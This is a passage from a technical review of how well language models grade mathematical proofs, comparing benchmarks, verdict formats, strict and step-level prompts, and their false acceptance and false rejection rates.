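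GPT-5's errors also appear to cluster within responses, contrary to the product formula's assumption that they are independent. GPT-5 flagged 5.6% of correct steps. If those false alarms had been independent, it would have accepted only about 59% of correct nine-step solutions, but it accepted 86% of correct responses. It also missed 21% of incorrect steps. Flawed responses contained about five incorrect steps on average, so if the misses had been independent, GPT-5 would almost never have accepted a flawed response, yet it accepted 10. The comparison is rough because many of the correct steps come from flawed responses, but both differences are large.

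When Pandit and colleagues raised gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high, its balanced F1 on individual steps rose from 61.5 to 74.6. Taking a majority vote over as many as 16 low-effort outputs from the smaller gpt-oss-20b barely changed its score. Voting corrects occasional grading mistakes, but it can't catch an error in the proof that most of the outputs miss.

Pandit and colleagues also argue that checking is easier than solving, because models correctly judged a larger share of the steps in their own solutions than they had correctly written. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a grader that marked every step correct would be right about exactly the correct steps, so the share it judged correctly would equal the share it wrote correctly. Any real skill at spotting errors would make the first share larger, even if the grader missed most errors.

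### University-level proofs: VerifierBench

VerifierBench, published in July 2026 as part of AdvancedMathBench, has 888 proofs written by models. Kong and colleagues took the problems from undergraduate courses, textbooks, doctoral qualifying examinations and a Chinese university contest. They favoured proofs on which one open model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, gave conflicting verdicts when run repeatedly, so the set contains more deceptive proofs than a random sample would.

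Experts with doctoral-level training marked the first fatal error and any recoverable errors before it, and explained their judgement. One proof tries to show that the circle is the shortest smooth closed curve enclosing a given area. It argues that a shortest curve must have constant curvature and therefore be a circle. The experts marked its conclusion, step 9, as fatally flawed because the proof never establishes that a shortest curve exists. They also marked a recoverable error in step 5, where the proof mixes two sign conventions. A grader that objected only to step 5 would correctly reject the proof but miss the fatal error.

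To detect such cases, Kong and colleagues score the grader's written report as well as its verdict. A second model, gpt-oss-120b, compares the report with the experts' notes. An error counts as found only if the grader points to the same step, gives essentially the same reason, and makes a claim that the proof's text supports. The scale has four levels:

- 1 for accepting a valid proof, or for rejecting a flawed one and finding all the relevant errors without material false charges;
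- 0.75 for finding the fatal error but missing smaller ones or adding a few false charges;
- 0.5 for rejecting a flawed proof without identifying its fatal error;
- 0 for the wrong verdict.

The model gpt-oss-120b was among the weakest on the benchmark at grading proofs, but it agreed with human assessors 96.7% of the time on the much easier task of comparing a report with an expert's notes.

| Grader (July 2026) | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Balanced F1, verdict only | Balanced F1, reasons included |
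|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 74.1 | 65.1 |
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 73.3% | 76.0 | 64.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 73.9 | 63.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.8% | 63.1% | 70.9 | 62.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0% | 49.0% | 64.4 | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 54.4 | 51.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 55.0 | 47.9 |

The open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the best score with reasons included, at 65.1. GPT-5.5 was best on verdicts alone but accepted 27% of the flawed proofs, while Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 62%. These are the newest models in any of the benchmark papers discussed here, but none is from late 2026, so the papers' scores may understate what the strongest current graders can do.

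The partial credit makes the last column hard to interpret. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of flawed proofs and scored 55.1 on them with reasons included. If that score is the average of the credits, its correct rejections averaged about 0.75 each. GPT-5.5 may have usually found the fatal error but missed smaller ones, or half of its rejections may have been perfect while the other half missed the fatal error. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected few flawed proofs, but its correct rejections averaged about 0.92, so its reasons were usually good.

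The false acceptance rates also depend on a strict definition of a flawed proof. Kong and colleagues count a proof as flawed if it has any marked error, even a recoverable one, although their instructions to annotators say that such errors do not necessarily invalidate a proof. Some false acceptances may therefore be sound arguments with a sign error, but they do not report how many. GPT-5.5 also rejected valid proofs, and 94 of the 95 such rejections in their error analysis were due to excessive strictness, such as objecting to a routine omission or a harmless choice of notation.

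The model gpt-oss-120b, which appears in both tables, rejected 80% of the flawed responses in Hard2Verify but only 39% of those in VerifierBench. VerifierBench's more advanced mathematics probably explains part of the drop. Kong and colleagues also selected for deceptive proofs, and their prompt asked for a general assessment and a list of errors, while Pandit and colleagues required a label for every step in Hard2Verify. The two papers alone don't show how much each difference contributed.

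Models that are better at writing proofs also tend to be better at rejecting flawed ones. Kong and colleagues ranked eleven models on both skills, using 31 qualifying-examination problems that appear in both the proof-writing and grading parts of AdvancedMathBench. The rank correlation between proof writing and scores on flawed proofs was 0.78. Proof writing had a correlation of only 0.21 with balanced F1, because some of the best provers, including GPT-5.5, also rejected many valid proofs.

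### The right step for the wrong reason

VerifierBench is unusual because it scores the grader's reasons. ProcessBench and Hard2Verify give full credit for the right index, even if the grader reached it by accident. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, found one way this can happen. They trained Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on critiques it had written with access to a correct reference solution. In some critiques, the model marked every intermediate step correct, then marked the last step incorrect because the final answer didn't match the reference.

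A grader can blame the last step of a proof because it doubts the result, without really checking the argument. If the first error is in that step, the grader still earns full credit on a location benchmark. This could happen in Hard2Verify when a proof omits a necessary case, because the annotators mark the omission at the conclusion.

To filter out these critiques, Tang and colleagues had the critic correct the solution from the error onward. They kept a critique only if the same model, in a separate check, found no fault in the corrected solution. About half the critiques passed. In a smaller run with 10,000 training examples, leaving out this filter lowered the trained model's score for locating errors from 40.2 to 37.2.

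When models tested on ProcessBench also had to give a valid correction, their scores fell steeply. On Omni-MATH, o1-mini scored 82.4 for location alone in the original paper, but 38.6 when it also had to correct the solution. On grade-school problems, it fell only from 93.2 to 88.0. The stricter test also penalises some genuine detections, because a grader can see that a step is invalid without being able to solve an olympiad problem. The drop on Omni-MATH therefore doesn't show that half of o1-mini's locations were lucky.

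A grader's written reason may also have little to do with how it reached its verdict. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined mistakes that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, made on ProcessBench. One solution simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44 instead of x + 59, and the grader repeated the faulty calculation and approved the step. In other cases, it treated a matter of style as a reasoning error. Zhou and colleagues suspected that the model was already inclined to accept or reject a step before it wrote its check.

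Zhou and colleagues tested this by changing the model's hidden state, the internal numbers from which it produces the next word. They used flawed solutions that the grader sometimes accepted and sometimes faulted at the right step. For each outcome, they averaged the hidden state at the paragraph break just before the grader discussed the erroneous step. They then added the difference between the two averages to the hidden state at later paragraph breaks, which made the grader stricter. On the expression above, it now did the arithmetic and found the mistake. When they applied the same change everywhere, the grader caught more errors but also rejected more correct solutions.

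The experiment suggests that a small grader's explanation can come at least partly from its inclination. Zhou and colleagues steered only models with at most 20 billion parameters, so larger graders may behave differently.

### Errors in the human labels

All of these scores treat the human marks as correct. Zheng and colleagues warn that ProcessBench may contain wrong error locations, especially on olympiad problems. Huang and colleagues looked for mistakes in the human marks of IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 graded solutions to olympiad-level proof problems. They reviewed solutions that human graders had given full marks but that a model had rejected when it used their method of checking a proof in progressively smaller parts. A benchmark counts each of these as a false rejection.

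| Grader | Cases reviewed | Baseless objection | Minor error | Real critical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20 | 18 | 1 | 1 |

In 8 of its 10 cases, Gemini 3 Pro Preview had found a critical error that the human graders had missed. The much weaker Qwen3-30B-A3B had done so in only 1 case in 20. Label errors therefore lower the scores of the strongest graders the most, and they can make a careful grader look too strict. Huang and colleagues conclude that benchmarks of this kind are no longer reliable for the best models.

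Under this method, GPT-5-mini rejected 15% of the solutions labelled correct. If the 20 reviewed cases are typical, half of those rejections were justified, and the actual false rejection rate was about 8%. That is close to the 8.3% that the benchmark records for a single ordinary check, so much of the apparent increase in false rejections under stricter grading may come from wrong labels. The single check's rate may be inflated in the same way, though, so stricter grading may still cause more false rejections.

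The samples are small, and Huang and colleagues were reviewing rejections by their own method. They also looked only at disagreements in one direction. A flaw that both the human and the model missed would not have appeared in the review, and the model's acceptance would still count as correct on the benchmark. The rate of false acceptance could therefore be higher than measured.

Huang and colleagues did not review Hard2Verify's labels in this way, but its scores are sensitive to the same problem because it has only 42 correct responses. GPT-5 rejected 6 of them. If 3 of those 6 contained errors that the annotators had missed, GPT-5's acceptance rate for correct responses would rise from 86% to 92%.

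## Comparisons of verdict formats on the same proofs

A benchmark score depends on both the grader and the verdict format it must use. Researchers can isolate the effect of the format by testing the same model on the same proofs and changing only the format. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 come close to this, although most also change the wording of the prompt.

A new verdict format may make a grader stricter, so that it accepts fewer flawed proofs but also rejects more correct ones. Or it may help the grader tell flawed proofs from correct ones, so that one kind of error falls without a matching rise in the other. Papers usually report precision and F1, which often don't distinguish between these effects. The false acceptance and false rejection rates do, and readers can often calculate both from the published scores.

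### An index or a label for every step

Pandit and colleagues gave 23 language models the same Hard2Verify solutions under two prompts. The models had to give the index of the first incorrect step under one prompt and label every step under the other, which also determines that index. Both prompts required reasoning and used the same rule for steps that rest on an earlier error.

In the table, each cell gives the result for the index prompt and then for the step labels.

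| Grader (2025) | Balanced F1, first error | Correct responses rejected | Flawed responses with first error located |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.7 → 75.7 | 21% → 14% | 63% → 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5 → 62.8 | 48% → 19% | 53% → 51% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 45.3 → 57.8 | 48% → 10% | 40% → 42% |
| GPT-5-mini | 60.0 → 63.3 | 14% → 19% | 46% → 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.3 → 38.6 | 19% → 2% | 26% → 24% |
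| Seed-OSS-36B | 45.2 → 33.6 | 12% → 2% | 30% → 20% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's ten-point gain came entirely from fewer false rejections. When it labelled every step, it accepted 12 more of the 42 correct responses but located two fewer first errors. Of the 23 models, 19 rejected fewer correct responses with step labels, but only 10 located more first errors. GPT-5 improved on both measures.

The direction is surprising because Tyen and colleagues found that older models reported more mistakes in sound reasoning when they had to produce more output. The wording of the prompts may be responsible. The index prompt describes the task as "to identify the first incorrect step", which suggests that there is one, whereas the other prompt asks neutrally whether each step is correct. Pandit and colleagues' explanation, that the models inspect each step more closely, fits GPT-5. It fits Gemini 2.5 Pro only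 if closer inspection mainly led the model to wrongly flag fewer sound steps.

Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, was more lenient when it had to label each step, and it located 32 first errors instead of 48. In one solution, it approved a step that stated a general identity after proving it for only one value. Judging that step separately did not help, because the model did not recognise the gap.

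With step labels, Seed-OSS-36B accepted 53% of the flawed responses and GPT-5 accepted 6%. The same rates are unknown for the index prompt, because its published score doesn't distinguish accepting a flawed response from rejecting it at the wrong step. The experiment therefore can't show which prompt accepts fewer flawed proofs, and it did not include a holistic prompt. Pandit and colleagues advise users to test both formats on their own grader.

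### The strict olympiad prompt

*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, November 2025) compares three prompts on the same proofs, and this comparison does include a verdict on the whole proof.

The first-error prompt, adapted from ProcessBench, has the grader review the steps in order and stop at the first error. The whole-proof prompt comes from the Open Proof Corpus, a large collection of human-graded proofs. It requires one verdict but includes explicit grading criteria. A proof can pass with a small slip that would lose a point in a competition. It fails if it calls a non-obvious step trivial, generalises from a pattern without proving it, skips heavy algebra or cites a theorem that is hard to find.

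Huang and Yang wrote the strict prompt for their olympiad system. It casts the model as a meticulous olympiad grader, and a solution counts as correct "only if every step is rigorously justified". The grader must log its checks and quote and classify each issue it finds, but it must not repair anything.

Huang and Yang designed this prompt for a loop in which a false alarm leads to only one more revision. The grader's report goes back to the prover, which revises the proof or clarifies a passage that the grader misread. An optional check first deletes mistaken findings from the report. The system accepts a proof only after it passes five times. Huang and Yang give no measurements, but they report from long use that the grader seldom misses critical errors and sometimes reports gaps that mathematicians would not consider gaps.

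Mahdavi and colleagues used the prompt to get a single yes-or-no verdict. A grader that rates a proof as viable but finds several small gaps must still answer yes or no, and the demand for rigour at every step pushes it towards no.

The first test of the prompts used 204 proofs, most of them flawed, from three 2025 competitions. With the first-error prompt, the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B had a precision of 18%, meaning that 18% of the proofs it accepted were correct. With the strict prompt, its precision was 58%. It accepted about one-seventh as many flawed proofs as with the first-error prompt, but its false rejection rate rose from 0.1% to 13%.

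The second set has 429 competition proofs and allows a fuller comparison. Accuracy figures elsewhere in the paper imply that about 22% of these proofs are correct, and this share can be used to convert precision into false acceptance. Each verdict is a majority vote of five.

| Grader and prompt (2025) | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, first error | 48% | 13% |
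| Qwen3-30B-A3B, whole proof | 40% | 9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, strict | 5% | 44% |
| gpt-oss-120b, first error | 9% | 33% |
| gpt-oss-120b, whole proof | 8% | 21% |
| gpt-oss-120b, each step separately | 1% | 64% |
| gpt-oss-120b, strict | 0.4% | 74% |

The grader checks the proof step by step under both the first-error and strict prompts, so step-by-step review cannot explain the large difference between them. The grading standard can explain it, because under the strict prompt an inadequately supported step is a reason to fail the proof.

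Graders made fewer errors of both kinds with the whole-proof prompt than with the first-error prompt. This held for both models in the table and for a third, GLM-4.5-Air, on both sets of proofs, though the difference was sometimes small. This is direct evidence that asking for the first error isn't enough to reduce false acceptance. It doesn't show that localization is harmful, because the whole-proof prompt also described much more clearly what should fail.

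A further test suggests that the strict prompt often rejects proofs without finding real mistakes. Mahdavi and colleagues collected solutions to 19 hard problems with numerical answers. Half of the solutions ended in the right answer. With the first-error prompt, Qwen3-30B-A3B accepted 75% of the solutions with right answers and 54% of those with wrong ones. With the strict prompt, it accepted 16% and 8%. The stronger gpt-oss-120b accepted only 2% of the right-answer solutions under the strict prompt. It is unlikely that the other 98% all reached the right answer by bad reasoning, though some presumably did.

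### Judging each highlighted step separately

Mahdavi and colleagues also tested full step-level checking with gpt-oss-120b. The model first divided the proof into steps. It then judged each step in turn, receiving the proof again each time with that step highlighted. A proof passed only if every step passed.

Step-by-step grading had higher precision than the whole-proof prompt (89% versus 74%), but recall, the share of correct proofs accepted, fell from 79% to 36%. Overall accuracy fell from 89% to 85%. As the table shows, the grader accepted about 85% fewer flawed proofs but rejected three times as many correct ones. Mahdavi and colleagues attribute the drop in recall to the rule that every step must pass. For a ten-step proof, a false alarm rate of about 10% per step would be enough to reduce recall to this level.

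Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often the prover succeeds. If 1% of its attempts are correct, the share of accepted proofs that are correct rises from 9% to 23%. But the gap between the pass rates for correct and flawed proofs, which controls learning speed in Rad and colleagues' model, falls from 0.71 to 0.35.

*LemmaBench* (2026), which tests models on lemmas from recent papers, found the same tendency in research-level mathematics. It compared judging a proof as a whole with giving a true-or-false verdict on every step. The step-level grader tended to reject proofs for imprecision that human readers would ignore, so the paper treats this grader's acceptance rate as a lower bound on the share of proofs that are correct.

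### The strict prompt on newer models

False rejection remained a problem with later models. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, April 2026) compared the strict prompt with two others on three sets of competition proofs. One was an open-ended request for a verdict with reasons, and the other had the grader judge the proof on a seven-point marking scale. The graders were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four smaller open models.

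For most models, the strict prompt brought false acceptance close to zero. It also caused the largest drops in balanced accuracy, up to 27.3% for GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of incorrect proofs rejected. If the 27.3% is in percentage points, as the paper's other gains and losses appear to be, GPT-5.2 must have rejected about 55 more of every 100 correct proofs, unless false acceptance rose.

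A strong grader has less to gain from such a prompt. In another comparison in the same paper, GPT-5.2, apparently with its best prompt, accepted only about 5% of flawed proofs, so rejecting all of them would have raised its balanced accuracy by only about 2.5 points. The smaller models accepted more flawed proofs to begin with, so a stricter prompt could remove more of their errors.

Naik and colleagues suggest that checking step by step makes a grader overlook parts of the proof that resolve an apparent local problem. This may happen, but the first-error prompt in the 2025 comparison also used step-by-step checking and led to far more lenient grading, so the demand for rigorous justification of every step is probably the larger cause.

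### Whether the grader found the real error

A false acceptance rate near zero could mean that a grader found the flaws or that it rejected nearly everything. To distinguish the two, researchers need to know where the flaws are, and the three sets of proofs did not include their locations. So Naik and colleagues had GPT-5 Mini describe the error in each of 140 flawed proofs, using a correct proof and the marking scheme, and inspected 15 of the descriptions themselves.

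They then used an AI coding agent to search for prompts that would get gpt-oss-120b to find the described errors. A second call to gpt-oss-120b checked whether the error the grader reported matched the description. The search produced 12 prompts. For 137 of the 140 proofs, at least one prompt led the grader to the right error. The strictest prompt, which told the grader to presume that a proof was incorrect, succeeded on only 108 by itself.

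So a fairly small model can find most of the errors if it checks the proofs in enough different ways. But the result overstates how well the method works, because the model had 12 chances at each proof and the researchers had tuned the prompts on those same proofs. They also didn't run this check on Huang and Yang's prompt, so we don't know how many of that prompt's rejections named a real error.

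Two other models were given the same proofs and prompts, and their rejections were usually for the right reason. With these prompts, gpt-oss-20b reported an error in 137 of the 140 proofs and Qwen3.5-35B in 90. About 85% of each model's reported errors matched the descriptions.

One of the 12 prompts, the first-error prompt, tells the grader to read from the beginning, stop at the first incorrect or unjustified step, and quote it. Another is the original open-ended request. Across all 1,000 proofs in IMO-GradingBench, gpt-oss-120b accepted more flawed proofs under the open-ended request than under any other prompt. The first-error prompt therefore reduced false acceptance, but so did the other ten, including one that told the grader to look for false lemmas and another that told it to try to repair the proof. The first-error prompt also called for a "strict" grader, so the improvement could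 come from the tone, the requirement to name a step, or both. The rejection rate for correct proofs also varied, and was as high as 37% under some of these prompts.

### The gains from ParaStepVerifier

The best case for step-level checking comes from ParaStepVerifier, a 2025 system by Guo and colleagues. It divides a solution into steps, merges very short ones with their neighbours, and calls the grader separately for each step. In each call, the grader sees the problem and the whole solution but judges whether that step follows from what came before. It also receives a checklist of four faults: guessing from examples, circular reasoning, mishandled inequalities and other logical fallacies.

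Guo and colleagues tested the system on 204 competition-problem solutions written by two 2025 models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. It had a higher F1 score than a single verdict with all four graders they tried. With QwQ-32B as the grader, the score rose from 52.9 to 74.3.

That score treats "flawed" as the positive class, and most of the solutions are flawed. The published scores imply that all 62 solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems are flawed, so a grader that rejects everything makes no errors on that part. On the full set, rejecting everything would score between 74 and 79. QwQ-32B with ParaStepVerifier does no better than that, and o1-mini does worse, at 71.4.

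Guo and colleagues also tested the splitting and the checklist separately. Their experiment is unusually informative because splitting without the checklist changes the format while leaving the standard nearly the same. Their F1 scores are precise enough to recover the underlying counts. In the table, the first number in each cell is how many more flawed solutions the grader rejected than with a plain single verdict, and the second is how many more sound ones. The set contains 120 to 134 flawed solutions and 70 to 84 sound ones.

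| Grader (2025) | Splitting only | Checklist only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | +9 / +7 | +24 / +9 | +41 / +15 |
| o1-mini | +16 / +6 | +7 / 0 | +21 / +6 |
| Qwen3-32B | +18 / +7 | +30 / +10 | +43 / +12 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −5 / −1 | +17 / +3 | +17 / +1 |

Splitting alone lowered QwQ-32B's false acceptance rate by about 7 percentage points and raised its false rejection rate by 8 to 10, so the grader became stricter but no better at telling flawed solutions from sound ones. Qwen3-32B's false acceptance rate fell somewhat more than its false rejection rate rose, while Gemini 2.0 Flash caught fewer flawed solutions.

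Splitting worked better once the grader had the checklist. With the checklist, splitting led Qwen3-32B to reject 13 more flawed solutions and only 2 more sound ones, and QwQ-32B to reject 17 more flawed solutions and 6 more sound ones. This is the clearest sign in these comparisons that step-level checking can improve a grader's judgement as well as make it stricter. Gemini 2.0 Flash already caught most of the flawed solutions with the checklist, and it caught no more with splitting.

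ParaStepVerifier lowered QwQ-32B's false acceptance rate by 31 to 34 percentage points, from about 60% to between 24% and 32%, but raised its false rejection rate by 18 to 21 points. Each evaluation cost about 2.6 times as much as a single verdict, but running the calls in parallel kept the extra waiting time small.

Guo and colleagues report even larger relative gains for long solutions, including a 50% improvement for o1-mini on solutions with more than nine steps. The scores for these long solutions match simple fractions such as 6/7 and 8/9, so they probably come from only a few solutions.

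### Why the two step-by-step tests disagree

Mahdavi and colleagues cite Guo and colleagues' result but did not reproduce it. Both teams rejected a proof if any step failed, so this aggregation rule can explain why false rejections rose in both tests but not why the results differed. Lack of context is unlikely to explain the difference either, since both systems appear to show the grader the rest of the proof.

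With a single verdict, QwQ-32B accepted about 60% of flawed solutions, while gpt-oss-120b accepted only 8% of the flawed proofs in its set, so step-level checking had far more errors to remove for QwQ-32B. The proofs also differed, but the results for Gemini 2.0 Flash support the same explanation, since it was the strongest of Guo and colleagues' four graders and gained the least from splitting.

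The definition of a bad step probably mattered too. ParaStepVerifier rejects a step for one of a few recognisable faults on a checklist. The grader in the other test decided only whether the highlighted step was correct, which leaves more room to object to a routine omission. The solutions Guo and colleagues used were also short, averaging about five steps, so there were fewer chances for a false alarm.

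The two results seem to disagree more than they do because they use different F1 scores. Guo and colleagues compute F1 for catching flawed solutions, whereas Mahdavi and colleagues compute it for accepting correct proofs. In both tests, the grader accepted fewer flawed proofs and rejected more correct ones.

### Locating an error with a reference solution

If graders misplace errors because they can't solve the problem, a reference solution should help. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, tested this on 1,002 solutions to grade-school problems and 2,077 to competition problems. Every solution contained an error, so the study measures only localization, not how often a model accepts a flawed solution or rejects a correct one.

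GPT-4o found the first error in 54% of the grade-school solutions without a reference and in 64% with one. On the competition problems, it improved only from 39% to 44%. Picking a step at random would have succeeded 18% of the time on the grade-school solutions and 10% on the competition problems. Whether a model could solve a problem was only weakly related to whether it could locate the error in someone else's solution.

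Part of the difficulty is that a correct solution may use a different method from the reference. In one example, the reference divides 72 rooms equally among three parts of a space station and then counts the kitchens in each part. The flawed solution sets up an equation instead and goes wrong only at the end, where it gives the number of kitchens in one part as the total. Few of its lines match any in the reference.

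Srivatsa and colleagues therefore had the model rewrite the reference to follow the flawed solution's method before it looked for the error. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 65% and 49%. But it lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model tuned for solving problems, on the grade-school set from 45% with no reference to 19%. That model often left the real mistake in its "corrected" version and changed later lines until they reached the right answer.

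Adding a marking scheme to the prompt can also reduce false acceptance without changing the verdict format. When Mahdavi and colleagues added one to the whole-proof prompt, Qwen3-30B-A3B's false acceptance rate on the set of 429 proofs fell from 40% to 15%, while its false rejection rate rose from 9% to 15%. This was a much better trade-off than the same model achieved with the strict prompt. On the harder set of 204 proofs, however, precision rose only from 23% to 24%.

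Individual cases show why the benefit varies. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes a proof of a Putnam problem that a grader called "essentially correct" and scored 7 out of 7. When given more context about the problem, the grader found that a key inequality fails for some values and gave the proof 1 point.

GPT-5 was harder to improve. Mahdavi and colleagues had it judge 48 attempts at two hard problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. All 48 had critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted 7. Neither a reference solution nor a vote over five judgements fixed this. One of the accepted proofs wrongly claims a one-to-one matching between a set of matrices and a set of coloured polygons with n + 1 corners. Each matrix actually corresponds to n + 1 polygons, one for each position of a marked corner, so the number of polygons is automatically divisible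 by n + 1. This proves nothing about the number of matrices. GPT-5 described the matching as clear and noted that the conclusion agreed with the known answer.

Step-level checking should expose this kind of error because the false claim is in one short passage. But a grader that checks the passage separately must still notice that the count is wrong.

### Strictness without localization

A grader can become stricter without naming any steps. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) does this with unanimous voting, where a proof passes only if every judgement in a group favours it. Even under the strictest version of the rule, human graders had failed about one in seven of the proofs that passed. Any test of whether localization improves grading should include a control of this kind, adjusted to reject the same share of correct proofs as the localizing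 grader, but none of the comparisons above does.

A first-error prompt does not have to be harsh. After their search for error-finding prompts, Naik and colleagues ran a second search for prompts that would also accept correct proofs. One of the resulting prompts still has the grader stop at the first bad step, but has it ignore minor notational issues and flag only genuine mathematical errors. They combined this prompt with seven others in a vote of 12 calls and accepted a proof if at least 8 verdicts were favourable. With this vote, gpt-oss-120b had false acceptance and false rejection rates of about 14% each on IMO-GradingBench.

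When Naik and colleagues merged the prompts into one longer prompt, the grader did only about as well as with an ordinary prompt. Repeating the best single prompt 12 times also fell short of the mixed set. Using different ways of looking for errors seems to have helped more than any one format, and the less demanding aggregation rule kept a correct proof from being rejected over a single objection.

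Small studies with strong models suggest that step-level checking may still catch errors that a holistic verdict misses. In Sun's test on research-level proofs, the flawed proofs that only the step-level grader caught contained false claims that were unfamiliar to the model and presented in a rigorous-looking form.

*Theoria* (2026) describes a system that certifies an answer only if it can build and check a step-by-step justification. It certified 9 wrong answers, compared with 14 for a holistic judge that could abstain. But of the 52 answers that the judge certified and the system declined, 42 were right. The paper concludes that precision alone does not justify choosing the system over a holistic judge.

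Piece-by-piece checking can also lose information. Outside mathematics, *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) compared judges that check an answer claim by claim against a reference with judges that assess it as a whole. It used three differently worded prompts for each design, so the results are less likely to be due to the wording of one prompt. On a set of long answers to ambiguous questions, Claude Opus 4.6 was right 88–94% of the time with the holistic prompts and 78% with the claim-by-claim ones. The two designs were nearly equal on a second set, which used questions that invite common misconceptions.

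The difference on the first set persisted even when a claim-by-claim prompt explicitly asked about completeness. One likely reason is that a judge checking the claims in an answer can overlook a missing claim. Similarly, a judge could fail to notice that a proof omits a necessary case.

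## Systems that split a proof and check the parts

In the comparisons above, judging each written step separately mostly made a grader stricter. Several systems from 2025 and 2026 split the proof in other ways, and some also rewrite it first or review the grader's objections afterwards. All of them call a model many times per proof, so an improvement over a single holistic verdict could come from the splitting, the added stages or the extra calls. Ablations, which remove one component and rerun the test, help separate these causes.

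### Halving the proof until an error appears

Huang and colleagues call their main method progressive pessimistic verification. The grader checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and so on, until it reaches a set number of rounds or a minimum piece size. It stops and fails the proof after the first round that finds a critical error, and passes the proof if no round finds one. Most of the experiments use three rounds, so a proof gets at most 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 checks. In each check after the first, the model sees the whole solution but must judge only one marked piece.

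GPT-5-mini's false rejection rate on IMO-GradingBench rose from 8% to 15%, while its false acceptance rate fell from about 34% to 18%. (The 34% is calculated from the published F1 score for a single check.) Correct proofs went from being 2.7 times as likely to pass as flawed ones to 4.6 times as likely. Extra false alarms alone would barely change that ratio, so the grader must also have missed fewer errors.

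Together, the checks rejected fewer correct proofs than independent checks would have. If each of seven checks had independently rejected 8% of correct proofs, only about 55% would have passed all seven, but 85% did.

Both error rates depend on imperfect labels. As described earlier, in about half of a small sample of GPT-5-mini's false rejections, the model had found critical errors that the human graders missed. The benchmark also counts a solution as correct only if it earned all seven points, but the grader is prompted to pass proofs with small, easily fixed slips. Some of the flawed proofs the grader accepted may therefore have been nearly complete.

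A better control for the splitting is a grader that checks the whole proof 12 times and rejects it if any check finds an error. The table compares the two methods. Token counts include input tokens, discounted to reflect their lower price.

| Grader and method | Balanced F1 | Tokens per proof |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, one check | 78 | 3,000 |
| GPT-5-mini, 12 whole-proof checks | 87 | 35,700 |
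| GPT-5-mini, progressive | 85 | 7,100 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, one check | 52 | 3,100 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 12 whole-proof checks | 77 | 40,700 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, progressive | 79 | 11,700 |

Checking the whole proof repeatedly worked about as well as splitting it, so the main benefit of splitting here is that it uses far fewer tokens. Part of that saving comes from stopping once a round finds an error, and repeated whole-proof checks could save tokens in the same way if they ran one after another.

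Huang and colleagues also tried a version that skips the whole-proof check and goes through the proof once, in small chunks. When the chunks were small enough, this version outperformed a single whole-proof check, though the benefit varied between datasets. This suggests that directing the grader's attention to one passage helps somewhat.

The method also helped a prover revise its work. Gemini 3 Pro Preview attempted the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and the researchers marked its final proofs by hand. It scored 13 of 42 points without a grader, 17 with 12 whole-proof checks per revision, and 22 with progressive checking. Progressive checking also used about a quarter fewer tokens than the repeated whole-proof checks. Four of the five points separating the two methods came from a single problem, so this is weak evidence that progressive checking is better.

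### Rewriting a proof as self-contained modules

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* has a model rewrite the proof so that its parts correspond to logical units, whereas halving a proof can cut through the middle of an argument. Each unit, or module, is a triple (P, c, π) of premises, a conclusion and a proof of that conclusion, all in ordinary language.

Two graphs connect the modules. One records which modules use the conclusions of others. It may not contain a cycle, which rules out circular arguments. The other records which modules inherit definitions and assumptions from a larger unit, as a claim inside a lemma does. Each module has at most one parent in this graph, so it cannot inherit conflicting assumptions from two places.

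Step 3 of the bounded-sequence proof might become this module:

- Premises: the sequence is bounded, its consecutive differences tend to 0, and a subsequence converges to L.
- Conclusion: far enough along, all terms between successive members of the subsequence are close to L.
- Proof: consecutive differences tend to 0.

In this form, the gap is easier to see, because no premise limits how many terms lie between two members of the subsequence.

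The full procedure has four stages. A model rewrites the proof, with an optional check that the new version is faithful to the original. The grader then judges each module in a separate call. It takes the conclusions of the modules it uses as given, but must first confirm that the proof has established those modules' premises. A further call, the calibrator, then reviews all the reported errors, discards minor objections and maps the rest back to the original proof. The system can repeat this process several times and combine the errors it finds.

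The paper supports the design with a theorem about context length, the amount of text a model must read at once. The theorem assumes that each part of every module has length at most L and that modules are nested at most D levels deep. A model of fixed size can then carry out the checks for a proof of n modules in about n calls, each reading an amount of text at most proportional to L(L + D + 1). This bound does not contain n, so a proof with more modules needs more calls but not longer ones. A model that reads the whole proof at once needs more context as the proof grows.

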